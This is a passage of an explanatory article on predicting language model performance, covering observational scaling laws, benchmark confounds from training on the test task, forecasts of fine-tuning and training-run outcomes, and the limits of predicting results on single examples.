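Fitting a scaling law usually requires training a series of small models with the same recipe. Thousands of models already have published test scores, but their developers used such different data and methods that training compute alone predicts those scores poorly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead measures scale by a model's scores on common benchmarks. This method requires no new training, but it does require the target model's benchmark scores, or enough results from its model family to estimate them.

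### From benchmark scores to capability

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The method then has these steps:

1. Reduce the eight scores to three numbers with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
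2. Within each family, fit a straight line from the logarithm of training compute to each component.
3. Across all families, fit an S-shaped curve from the components to the score on the target task.

For a model in family f with benchmark scores B and training compute C, the equations are

S = γB

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

score = (1 − h) + h / (1 + exp(−(β·S + α)))

S is the list of three components, and γ contains the benchmark weights. β·S is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight in β. The floor, 1 − h, was zero in most fits.

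Only the second equation depends on the family. Some developers get more capability from the same compute, so θ_f and ν_f differ between families. The third equation assumes that two models with the same components get the same target score, however their developers trained them. Under this assumption, a forecaster can fit one curve to models from every family, and can skip the second equation for a model like GPT-4, whose training compute is secret but whose benchmark scores are public.

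### One forecast

The components are weighted sums of benchmark scores, so the last equation can use those scores directly. The table applies the published weights for predicting GSM8K performance to Llama 2 70B's scores. These weights are for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include their reasoning. The inputs do not include the GSM8K score.

| Benchmark | Weight | Llama 2 70B's score | Product |
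|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.03 | 0.698 | 3.51 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.04 | 0.673 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | −0.10 | 0.873 | −0.09 |
| WinoGrande | 0.96 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.75 | 0.449 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | −2.39 | 0.825 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval | 2.58 | 0.299 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The products and the constant add up to about 0.4, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) gives a forecast of 60%. With the weights for ordinary prompting, the forecast is 17%. For Llama 2 7B, the forecasts are 16% with chain-of-thought prompting and 6% with ordinary prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting should therefore add about 43 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would underestimate how much it helps large ones.

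The same law can also express any model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For phi-2, a small model trained partly on synthetic text, this is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations on this task, more than 50 times the compute used to train phi-2. Ruan and colleagues pointed out that the training figure leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

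To test extrapolation, the researchers usually fitted the law to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. They tried four tasks that others had labeled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of the usual one because too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores.

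On all four tasks, the components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than training compute did, even though many of the models used for fitting scored barely above chance. When the researchers repeated the test with different limits, the components had the lower overall error in seven of eight comparisons. The forecast was only roughly right for a further task, converting words into phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

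Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts matched the results well on the emergent tasks but were somewhat off on GSM8K with ordinary prompting. This is good evidence that the curves apply beyond the original models, but each forecast still used the new model's own benchmark scores.

There is less evidence on agents, which are models that act over many steps. The researchers had fewer than 30 models with scores on AgentBench or AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, and held out the best tenth to test their forecasts. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were close, although every model used for fitting scored more than 10% lower than the held-out models. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench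 instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had the largest weight in the forecasts for both collections, so coding skill seems to matter a lot for agents.

Testing a new prompting method on 47 models is still a lot of work. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as the full set, whereas even 20 models picked at random did much worse.

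### Why three numbers are enough

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few scores are enough to predict most of the others. The first principal component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together account for about 97%. BenchPress uses this correlation to fill gaps in a table of published scores.

The sample would produce a large first component even if the models had no general intelligence. Its models range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and any skills that improve with compute will be correlated over such a range. Height and vocabulary would be correlated in the same way among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. The results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fit this explanation. In its larger sample, three components accounted for about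 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute.

A component that explains little overall can still matter for one task. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the third component has a weight of 40, compared with 6 for the first. These weights aren't directly comparable because the third component varies much less between models, but a forecaster who kept only the first, "general" component would lose information about arithmetic.

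### Training on the test task

Observational laws rely on the assumption that benchmark scores mean the same thing for every model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that they often don't, because developers increasingly train models with the tests in mind. Some add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, while others choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. This is legitimate, unlike training on leaked test questions, but it changes the score a model gets for a given amount of compute.

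The researchers took 56 base models and fitted

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. At equal compute, the newer models were ahead by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which could easily be chance. Older models had gained far more from the practice.

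The gap was also reproduced deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models. These copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and training both groups further on the tasks removed the lead.

The newer models' advantage probably does not come from memorizing test questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when scoring compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full answers. They did better than older models when the same questions were in multiple-choice format, with the options listed in the prompt, as in MMLU.

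Training on exam questions can distort an observational forecast. Suppose it raises Llama 2 70B's MMLU score by 7 points without making the model any better at math. The GSM8K forecast would still rise from 60% to 68%. Ruan and colleagues let each model family convert compute into capability at its own rate, but that doesn't correct for a family whose benchmark scores overstate its ability on other tasks.

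Fine-tuning every model before testing corrects for differences in preparation, but it requires access to the models. It also measures how well a model would do after equal preparation, whereas someone who plans to use a released model as it is needs its score without this added fine-tuning.

### One small model per family

A developer deciding whether to train a large model has no benchmark scores for it yet. Fitting a separate line for its family takes several smaller models, which may not exist either. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the requirement to one. They assumed that all families improve with scale at the same rate but start from different levels:

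skill k = a_fk + b_k1 log N + b_k2 log D + b_k3 log N log D

N and D are again model size and training tokens. Only the starting level a_fk depends on the family. An S-shaped curve then converts a weighted sum of the skills into each benchmark score.

For example, suppose a test depends on one skill, guessing scores zero, and making a model ten times larger raises ln(p/(1 − p)) by 1, where p is the model's score. If a family's 7-billion-parameter (7B) model scores 40%, its 70B model should score 64%. If another family's 7B model scores 55%, its 70B model should score 77%.

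Sharing skills across benchmarks also reduces the number of constants. With 30 model families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 159, while a simpler method that gives each family its own starting level on every benchmark has 396.

Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For each test family, they revealed only the smallest model's scores and predicted those of the larger models. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately, and Sloth often beat the other methods. Giving all families the same starting level worked on some benchmarks but was usually worse.

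The starting level accounts for differences in data quality and post-training, so it partly corrects for training on the test task. The correction works best when such training improves a whole skill. If a developer trains a model for GSM8K alone, three shared skills cannot represent the change. Polo and colleagues treated base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests, as separate families.

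Polo and colleagues named the three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, but good forecasts don't show that these skills exist. The researchers proved that the data determine the skills only up to certain transformations. For instance, replacing a "math" skill and a "language" skill with their sum and difference would not change any prediction. The skills also depend on how many the researchers choose to fit, and when they fitted two instead of three, instruction following was no longer separate from the others.

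Sloth's estimates of how best to allocate compute should also be treated with caution. For a compute budget of 3.3 × 10²² operations, the estimated best choice for reasoning was a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens. For knowledge, it was a model with 0.37 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both token counts are limits that were set from the range of the data, so the true optimum may lie outside that range.

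### Forecasting agents by release date

Developers of the strongest models rarely disclose size or compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore tried the release date as a substitute in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They also tried the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers, as intermediate steps.

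Each method was fitted to earlier models and used to predict later ones, using 38 models and six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the RMSE, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models that had the best score so far.

| Middle step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

For agent tasks, one study predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its score from that rating, because nearly every leading model has a rating. The study made a low forecast for models in a simple agent program, and a high one that also used the best results on public leaderboards. The choice of program greatly affects the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in the simple program and 62% in the best public one.

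| Forecast for January 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | – |

Checking the low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench fairly would require running models from January 2026 in the same simple program, with its limit of 50 messages. Scores that companies obtain with more elaborate programs should be compared with the high forecasts instead. Until the forecasts are compared with actual scores in this way, they are not evidence that the method works. The back-tests are evidence that it works, but some covered only two months, and none involved agent tasks.

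Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too cautious, because they fitted the curves almost entirely to models that did not reason at length before answering. They were also very uncertain about some dates. Their best guess for when a model would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The best score a budget can buy

A developer with a fixed compute budget may want to know what good post-training can achieve, since the average released model may have had little of it. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates a boundary that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute should score below:

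boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

The researchers avoided fitting the best score because a few outliers would then determine the curve. Instead, the penalty for a score above the curve is 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and the penalty for a score below is 0.02 times its distance. With 100 models at the same compute, raising the curve slightly lowers the total penalty by 0.98 times the size of the shift for each model above the curve and raises it by 0.02 times the shift for each model below. These changes cancel when two models are above the curve and 98 are below.

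They divided about 5,000 leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA (difficult science questions), the share of later models below the boundary was within two points of 98%. That margin allows anywhere from none to 4% of models above a boundary meant to have 2% above it. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The curve did 21% better on the uneven penalty, which also reflects how far scores are from the boundary. The checks covered only compute levels seen in both periods, so they tested whether the boundary was stable over time, not whether it extrapolates to more compute.

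The boundary moved most on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a math test, and slightly on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. The researchers then evaluated 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundary was still above the best scores on most benchmarks, but newer models exceeded it on MATH Level 5, mainly at high compute.

A separate fit by model size and release date estimated that the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Small models can still use a lot of training compute, since training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The leaderboard boundary at 10²⁴ operations was 54% on MATH Level 5, well below 94%, so that boundary would be a poor guide for a new model.

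Some of the rise in math scores may come from training on the test task. The boundary includes any such gains because it describes what developers achieve by any method. Refitting it for each period shows that it shifted, but not why.

### What the public record leaves out

Missing compute figures affect these methods differently. Sloth and the comparison of older and newer models need token counts, so they leave out models whose developers don't publish them. Observational laws need compute only to link capability back to training, and the agent forecasts don't use it. *Prescriptive Scaling* checks its S-shaped boundary on closed models, but only those whose compute is known. In that check, the boundary for GPQA was close to one from a more flexible curve.

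Leaked test questions are harder to correct for. Ruan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not account for them. The boundary study checked for leaks from AIME 2025, a math contest held that February. If its questions had leaked into training data, models released afterward should do better on it than their scores on an older math test predict. Across 90 models, they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A modest leak is still possible, and this comparison would miss a leak that affected both tests.

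None of these studies fully corrects for selective publication. The 2,400 extra models help with gaps in the leaderboard, but someone chose to release those too. Suppose scores at one compute level follow a bell curve and developers publish only the better half of their models. The average published score would then be 0.8 standard deviations too high. The 98th percentile of published scores would be the 99th percentile of all scores, only about 0.3 standard deviations above the true 98th percentile. A boundary is therefore less sensitive than an average to unpublished failures, but it will be too low if developers keep their strongest models private.

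## Can the outcome of fine-tuning or an unfinished run be predicted?

Most forecasts of a large model's scores cover only its performance at the end of pretraining, but developers usually then fine-tune the model or train it with reinforcement learning. These forecasts don't account for how much the later training adds, which was a lot for OpenAI's o3, or how well a particular model responds to it.

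*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining can hurt a model's performance after fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints from three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, either to follow instructions or to work with images. A scaling law for loss would not predict this harm, because it predicts that more training tokens always help.

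### Which model should a developer fine-tune?

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) asked which of two models will score higher after fine-tuning when the models have the same size but different pretraining.

The researchers took a model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. They varied the training objective, the mixture of data, and how they filtered or labeled the text. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: common-sense questions, questions with retrieved documents in the prompt, and factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. For each measure taken before fine-tuning, the table gives the share of the 1,225 pairs of variants that it ordered correctly.

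| Measure | Common sense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing between models by ordinary perplexity gave the wrong answer more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance. The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others were trained to fill in short passages missing from the text, which earlier research had linked to better results after fine-tuning. A variant trained on next-token prediction could therefore have better perplexity but perform worse after fine-tuning.

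The better measures cut the error by about half. On common-sense tasks, the error fell from 69.4% with perplexity to 31.3% with the best single measure. Zeng and colleagues also trained boosted trees to compare two models using five measures together. The trees had errors of 25% to 27% in repeated tests on variants not used to train them.

The comparison with perplexity makes these gains look larger than they are. Perplexity picks the wrong model 69.4% of the time, so a developer who always chose the model with the worse perplexity would be right 69.4% of the time. That matches the best single measure on common-sense tasks and is only about six points below the trees. But nobody could have known in advance to reverse perplexity, and the reversal might disappear among models with the same training objective.

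The trees were about 90% accurate on the 20% of model pairs that differed most after fine-tuning, but close to chance on the 20% that differed least. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models loses little performance. When the researchers ranked the models from these comparisons, the best model was always among the top seven or eight, so a developer could fine-tune only those.

### Predicting a result from a short trial

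A developer may instead have one model and many candidate datasets. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the score of a fine-tuned model from 24 features of the dataset and a short trial run.

Fourteen of the features are measured before training and describe the dataset, including its size, the length of its texts, the share of near-duplicates and the original model's perplexity on it. The other ten come from the first 100 training steps and include the starting loss, how fast the loss falls and how much it fluctuates. Boosted trees predict the score from all 24 features.

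The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times. They made the datasets by sampling 500 to 25,000 examples from public instruction collections, selecting subjects and adding wrong labels. They also varied the learning rate and batch size. All runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives the errors in predicting MMLU scores for 370 held-out runs.

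| Method | RMSE, in points | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trial's loss curve | 7.43 | 33% |
| Original model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 33% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49% |
| Trial features only | 3.38 | 56% |
| How fast the trial's loss falls | 3.33 | 68% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 86% |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95% |

Combining the dataset features with the trial features more than halved the error of using either alone. A trial can reveal unstable training that a description of the data would miss, and the dataset features can help detect problems that have not yet affected the loss. Without the dataset features, predictions based only on how fast the loss falls were slightly more accurate than those using all the trial features.

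These runs were unusually varied. The reported R² values imply that the true scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, partly because many runs damaged the model. Predicting small differences between sensible datasets is harder. Many datasets were also altered versions of the same few collections, so a held-out run could closely resemble some of the visible ones.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, fitting a new predictor for each. The RMSE was 5.02 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. TuneAhead still did better than ProxyLM, but by only 0.25 points on Qwen2-0.5B. These results show that the features are useful for other models, but they don't show that a predictor fitted to one model works on another.

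TuneAhead seems most useful for screening out bad runs. If a developer wants a score above 55% and fully trains only the runs TuneAhead predicts will reach it, they keep 94.5% of the successful runs and save 58% of the compute. Nearly all the selected runs succeed. Errors matter more when the goal is close to the best score achieved. With a threshold of 70%, which only 2.9% of runs reach, fewer than a third of the selected runs succeed.

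The features may also help researchers fix a poor run. One run ended with an MMLU score of 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its trial had been unstable, and its dataset was full of near-duplicates. The researchers lowered the learning rate, changed other optimizer settings and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made all these changes at once, so it is unclear which ones helped.

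### What a longer trial can and cannot reveal

Two fine-tuning runs with the same settings can end with different scores, so even the best possible predictor would make errors. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) divided this uncertainty into a part that a longer trial can reduce and a part that it cannot.

Let R be the final score and I_c everything the forecaster knows after a trial of c steps. The best possible forecast is the average of R given that information. Its expected squared error is

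L(c) = E[Var(R | I_c)] = L_int + V(c)

Var is the variance that remains once the forecaster has the information, and E averages it over the possible trials. L_int is what would remain if the forecaster could watch the whole run:

L_int = E[Var(R | I_∞)]

V(c) is the rest, which shrinks toward zero as the trial gets longer. The split follows from the definitions, so it needs no assumption about how models learn.

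The second result, about how fast V(c) can shrink, does need assumptions. Each training step uses a random batch of data, which pushes the parameters in a slightly random direction. A trial can't reveal the random pushes still to come. If training has settled into a stable region and the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/c^ρ, with ρ above 1/2 and at most 1, then for long trials V(c) is at least about

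K/c^α, where α = 2ρ − 1

For example, when ρ = 0.75, α is 0.5, so at this limit a trial must be four times as long to halve the removable variance. The formula describes the later, stable part of training and may not fit the first few steps.

Here is an invented example with V(c) = 400/c. The typical error is the square root of the total variance, in points.

| Trial length | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
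|---|---|---|---|
| Removable variance, V(c) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Typical error if L_int = 1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Typical error if L_int = 25 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

On the first task, the longest trial cuts the error by about two-thirds. On the second, the same trial hardly helps.

A developer should stop the trial when another step costs more than the accuracy it adds. If each step costs λ, and γ converts that cost into squared error, the best length is

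c* = (αK/(γλ))^(1/(α+1))

In the example, setting γλ to 0.04 per step gives c* = √(400/0.04) = 100 steps. The best trial length is the same for both tasks because L_int does not appear in this formula. But a developer who only needs to know whether the error will fall below three points has no reason to run a trial on the second task, since no trial could bring the error that low.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on several tasks, with 1,500 runs for each combination of task and trial length. They sorted the tasks into three groups. On tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive, uncertainty about the outcome fell so quickly that the dataset features were nearly enough to predict it. On GSM8K, uncertainty fell slowly, so a longer trial was worthwhile. On tasks with noisy labels or unclear answers, much of the uncertainty never went away.

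With 25-step trials, the sorting agreed with the full analysis on 69% of tasks. Agreement rose to 90% at 100 steps and was no higher at 200, which used 71% more computing resources. TuneAhead's accuracy also leveled off at about 100 steps. Both results come from LoRA, so the best trial length may differ for other kinds of fine-tuning.

The experiments illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it. The researchers measured how much results varied between random seeds, not the error of the best possible forecast. They also adjusted the measured curves to remove any rises, and used the fitted curves to sort tasks into the groups being compared.

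### Reading the first fifth of a run

A developer can also forecast the rest of a run from its beginning and stop it early if the predicted result is poor. Zhao and colleagues tested such forecasts on 682 real runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individuals and groups had posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The forecasters received the first 20% of each run and predicted its loss or reward at eight later points. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also received the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code.

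The simplest forecast is that nothing will change, so the researchers measured every method against repeating the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (forecast's mean absolute error) / (error from repeating the last value)

Suppose the last observed loss is 3.0 and the next two values are 2.8 and 2.6. Predicting 3.0 for both gives an average error of 0.3. A forecast of 2.7 and 2.5 has an average error of 0.1, so its skill is 0.67. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that is worse than repeating the last value has a negative skill.

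The overall skill is one minus the geometric mean of the runs' error ratios, so a good overall skill can hide some bad forecasts. For example, error ratios of 0.1 and 1.6 have a geometric mean of 0.4, which gives an overall skill of 0.6, even though the second forecast was worse than doing nothing.

| Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.70 | 0.66 |
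| Fine-tuning loss | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning together | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Hugging Face users' runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter on loss was LC-PFN, a neural network built to continue learning curves, which took only the numbers as input. On smooth loss curves it was nearly as good as the best language models, but it needed more of the run. With only the first 10% of the run, LC-PFN had a skill of 0.18 on a smaller set of questions, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

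Rewards are much noisier than losses, so repeating the last value is a strong forecast. Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill at predicting rewards, 0.43, which fell to 0.33 without the description and code. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting fine-tuning loss, but its skill on rewards was −0.15.

Most of the drop in accuracy on Hugging Face users' runs came from sparse, noisy logs. These logs had about 7 measurements for every 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the other runs. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better logs to the same density and added similar noise, the best accuracy any smooth curve could reach fell by 95% as much as it had on the users' runs. Developers who want useful forecasts should therefore record results often.

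In a comparison of 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones, no method reliably warned that a run would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell a failing run from a healthy one 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the planned training away. When it was 10% away, the best models could do so only 61% to 67% of the time. When one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs, none of the general methods caught half of the failures. Loss and reward may contain little warning of failure, in which case a monitor would need other information, such as the model's outputs or gradients.

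### Past runs help more than extra effort

Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three similar finished runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. The three came from a database of 1,726 runs, and none belonged to the same set of experiments as the run being predicted. With a database of only 17 runs, the nearest match was less similar, and the error fell by 10%, which could have been chance.

This gain did not require a language model. FT-PFN, a curve fitter that can use other runs, had a skill of 0.82 when given the same three neighbors, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 129 runs created later, an ordinary method based on decision trees and fitted to past runs reached 0.76, while the two leading language models reached 0.74. A developer with good records may not need an expensive language model to predict loss curves.

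A small language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 918 past runs, predicted loss about as accurately as Claude Opus 5. For rewards, a 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way did worse than simply repeating the last value, and adding more public runs made it worse still. Letting the leading models write code and search the literature multiplied the cost of a forecast by 2 to 18 but improved skill by at most 0.11.

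Language models have a clearer advantage when something will change later in the run. Given a description of a later code change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered 36 pairs of runs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, which stopped training the model's token representations partway through. The pairs differed only in learning rate, schedule and random seed, so this is closer to one correct judgment than to 36. On 33 pairs with different learning rate schedules, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

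Forecasts can also save compute when a developer trains many versions of a model at once. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sets of pretraining runs, 85 runs in all. They paused every run at 20% and continued only the one in each set that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the chosen run's final loss was very close to the best in its set. To get equally close by continuing the runs that were ahead at that point, a developer would have had to finish a quarter to half of the runs, so the forecasts saved 34% of the compute in one group of sets and 43% in the other. The forecasts gave no advantage in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

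### Compute curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is more predictable when developers control the training recipe and measure progress carefully. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the share of correct answers, R, after an amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.65, B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor. The score is then 0.45 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.57 after 10,000 and 0.63 after 20,000.

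The whole project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the longest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the curve they fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

The researchers had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, so every point on the curve is an average of 16,000 answers and much less noisy than an ordinary reward log. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress was less regular. These choices, and using up to half of the run instead of a fifth, help explain why their forecasts worked while most methods failed on the public reward curves.

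Forecasting the second half of a run can also be easy. In the invented example, doubling the compute from 20,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours raises the score by only about two points, so repeating the last value would be nearly right. Comparing recipes is a harder test, because a recipe that is behind early can have a higher ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but led to higher final scores, and the fitted curves correctly predicted that longer answers would end up scoring higher.

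Estimates of the ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeated runs, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise. Some differences were much larger. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The method also requires stable training, and some recipes that Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

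The curves predict scores on problems like those used in training. In runs with small batches, these scores kept improving after scores on other tests had stopped rising, so a developer who relied on the curves would have overestimated the improvement on those other tests.

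## Why has single-example prediction been studied less?

Nearly all the forecasts so far concern average scores. Jin and Ren (2024) noted this imbalance in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, where they predicted which examples a model forgets during fine-tuning. They cited the papers by Xia, Ye, Schram and their colleagues as work that predicts task performance across datasets and training setups. They called example-level prediction "more fine-grained and under-explored".

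Single-example prediction is by definition more fine-grained than predicting an overall score, since anyone who can predict the result on every example can add up the results to get the score. The claim that it is under-explored needs checking, because researchers have an obvious reason to describe their own topic as neglected, and three papers are a small sample. The evidence suggests that the claim was fair in 2024 and is now only partly true.

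### Random errors cancel in an average

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.7, and its errors are independent. The standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

so 95% of the time the score will fall within about 3 points of 70%. For any one question, the best guess is that the model will get it right, and that guess is wrong 30% of the time. Adding more questions makes the average more certain but doesn't improve the single guess.

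Knowing which questions are hard helps, but the gain can be small. Suppose the model has a 0.95 probability of answering correctly on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, which still averages 0.70. A forecaster who knows both probabilities will predict success on the easy half and failure on the hard half, and will be wrong 5% and 45% of the time, or 25% overall. Always predicting success would be wrong 30% of the time, so knowing the probabilities perfectly removes only a sixth of the errors.

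Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard formula that separates the two sources of variation:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

In the example, the total variance of 0.21 is the sum of 0.0625 and 0.1475. A predictor can explain the first part by learning which questions are hard, but it can't explain the second, because the model picks its answers partly at random. The best possible R² for single answers is therefore 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.30, which would be poor for predicting average scores.

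A forecaster can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. Researchers can check such forecasts in groups, for example by seeing whether the model correctly answers about 45% of the questions with a forecast of 0.45. Checking the forecast for one question takes much more work, because measuring a probability near 0.45 with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 answers to that question, or 100,000 answers for a test of 1,000 questions.

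The size of this problem depends on how random real models' answers are. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured this randomness with six models and 200 questions from each of three tests. They wrote five versions of every question, and each model answered each version five times. On DROP, a reading test, choosing the best model for a question from one answer per model gave a different result 47% of the time from choosing it using all the answers. Rewording a DROP question changed the results slightly more than asking it again in the same words.

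On GPQA, the model that appeared best changed between samples for 97% of questions. This figure overstates the instability, because with six models and 25 answers each, one unusual answer may be enough to change which model appears best. Still, a single recorded answer per question is unreliable evidence of what a model can do on that question.

### Separating a real decline from chance

Training is also partly random. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) asked whether larger models do better on every example or only on average. They used BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

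The obvious way to compare model sizes on single examples is to train one model of each size and compare their answers. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, the largest BERT did worse than the next size down on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller model fine-tuned with different seeds gave different answers on about 8% of examples, even though their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, so the 4.5% could be mostly chance.

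To measure the real effect, the researchers pretrained each of five model sizes ten times with different seeds, then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task. This gave them 50 models per size. They defined an example's accuracy at a given size as the share of those models that get it right. Even an average over 50 models will make some examples look worse at the larger size by luck, so they estimated how many:

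1. Count the examples whose accuracy falls by at least some threshold, such as 40 points, from the smaller size to the larger.
2. Split the pretrained models into two mixed groups, each with five small and five large ones. Both groups have the same makeup, so any difference between them is chance.
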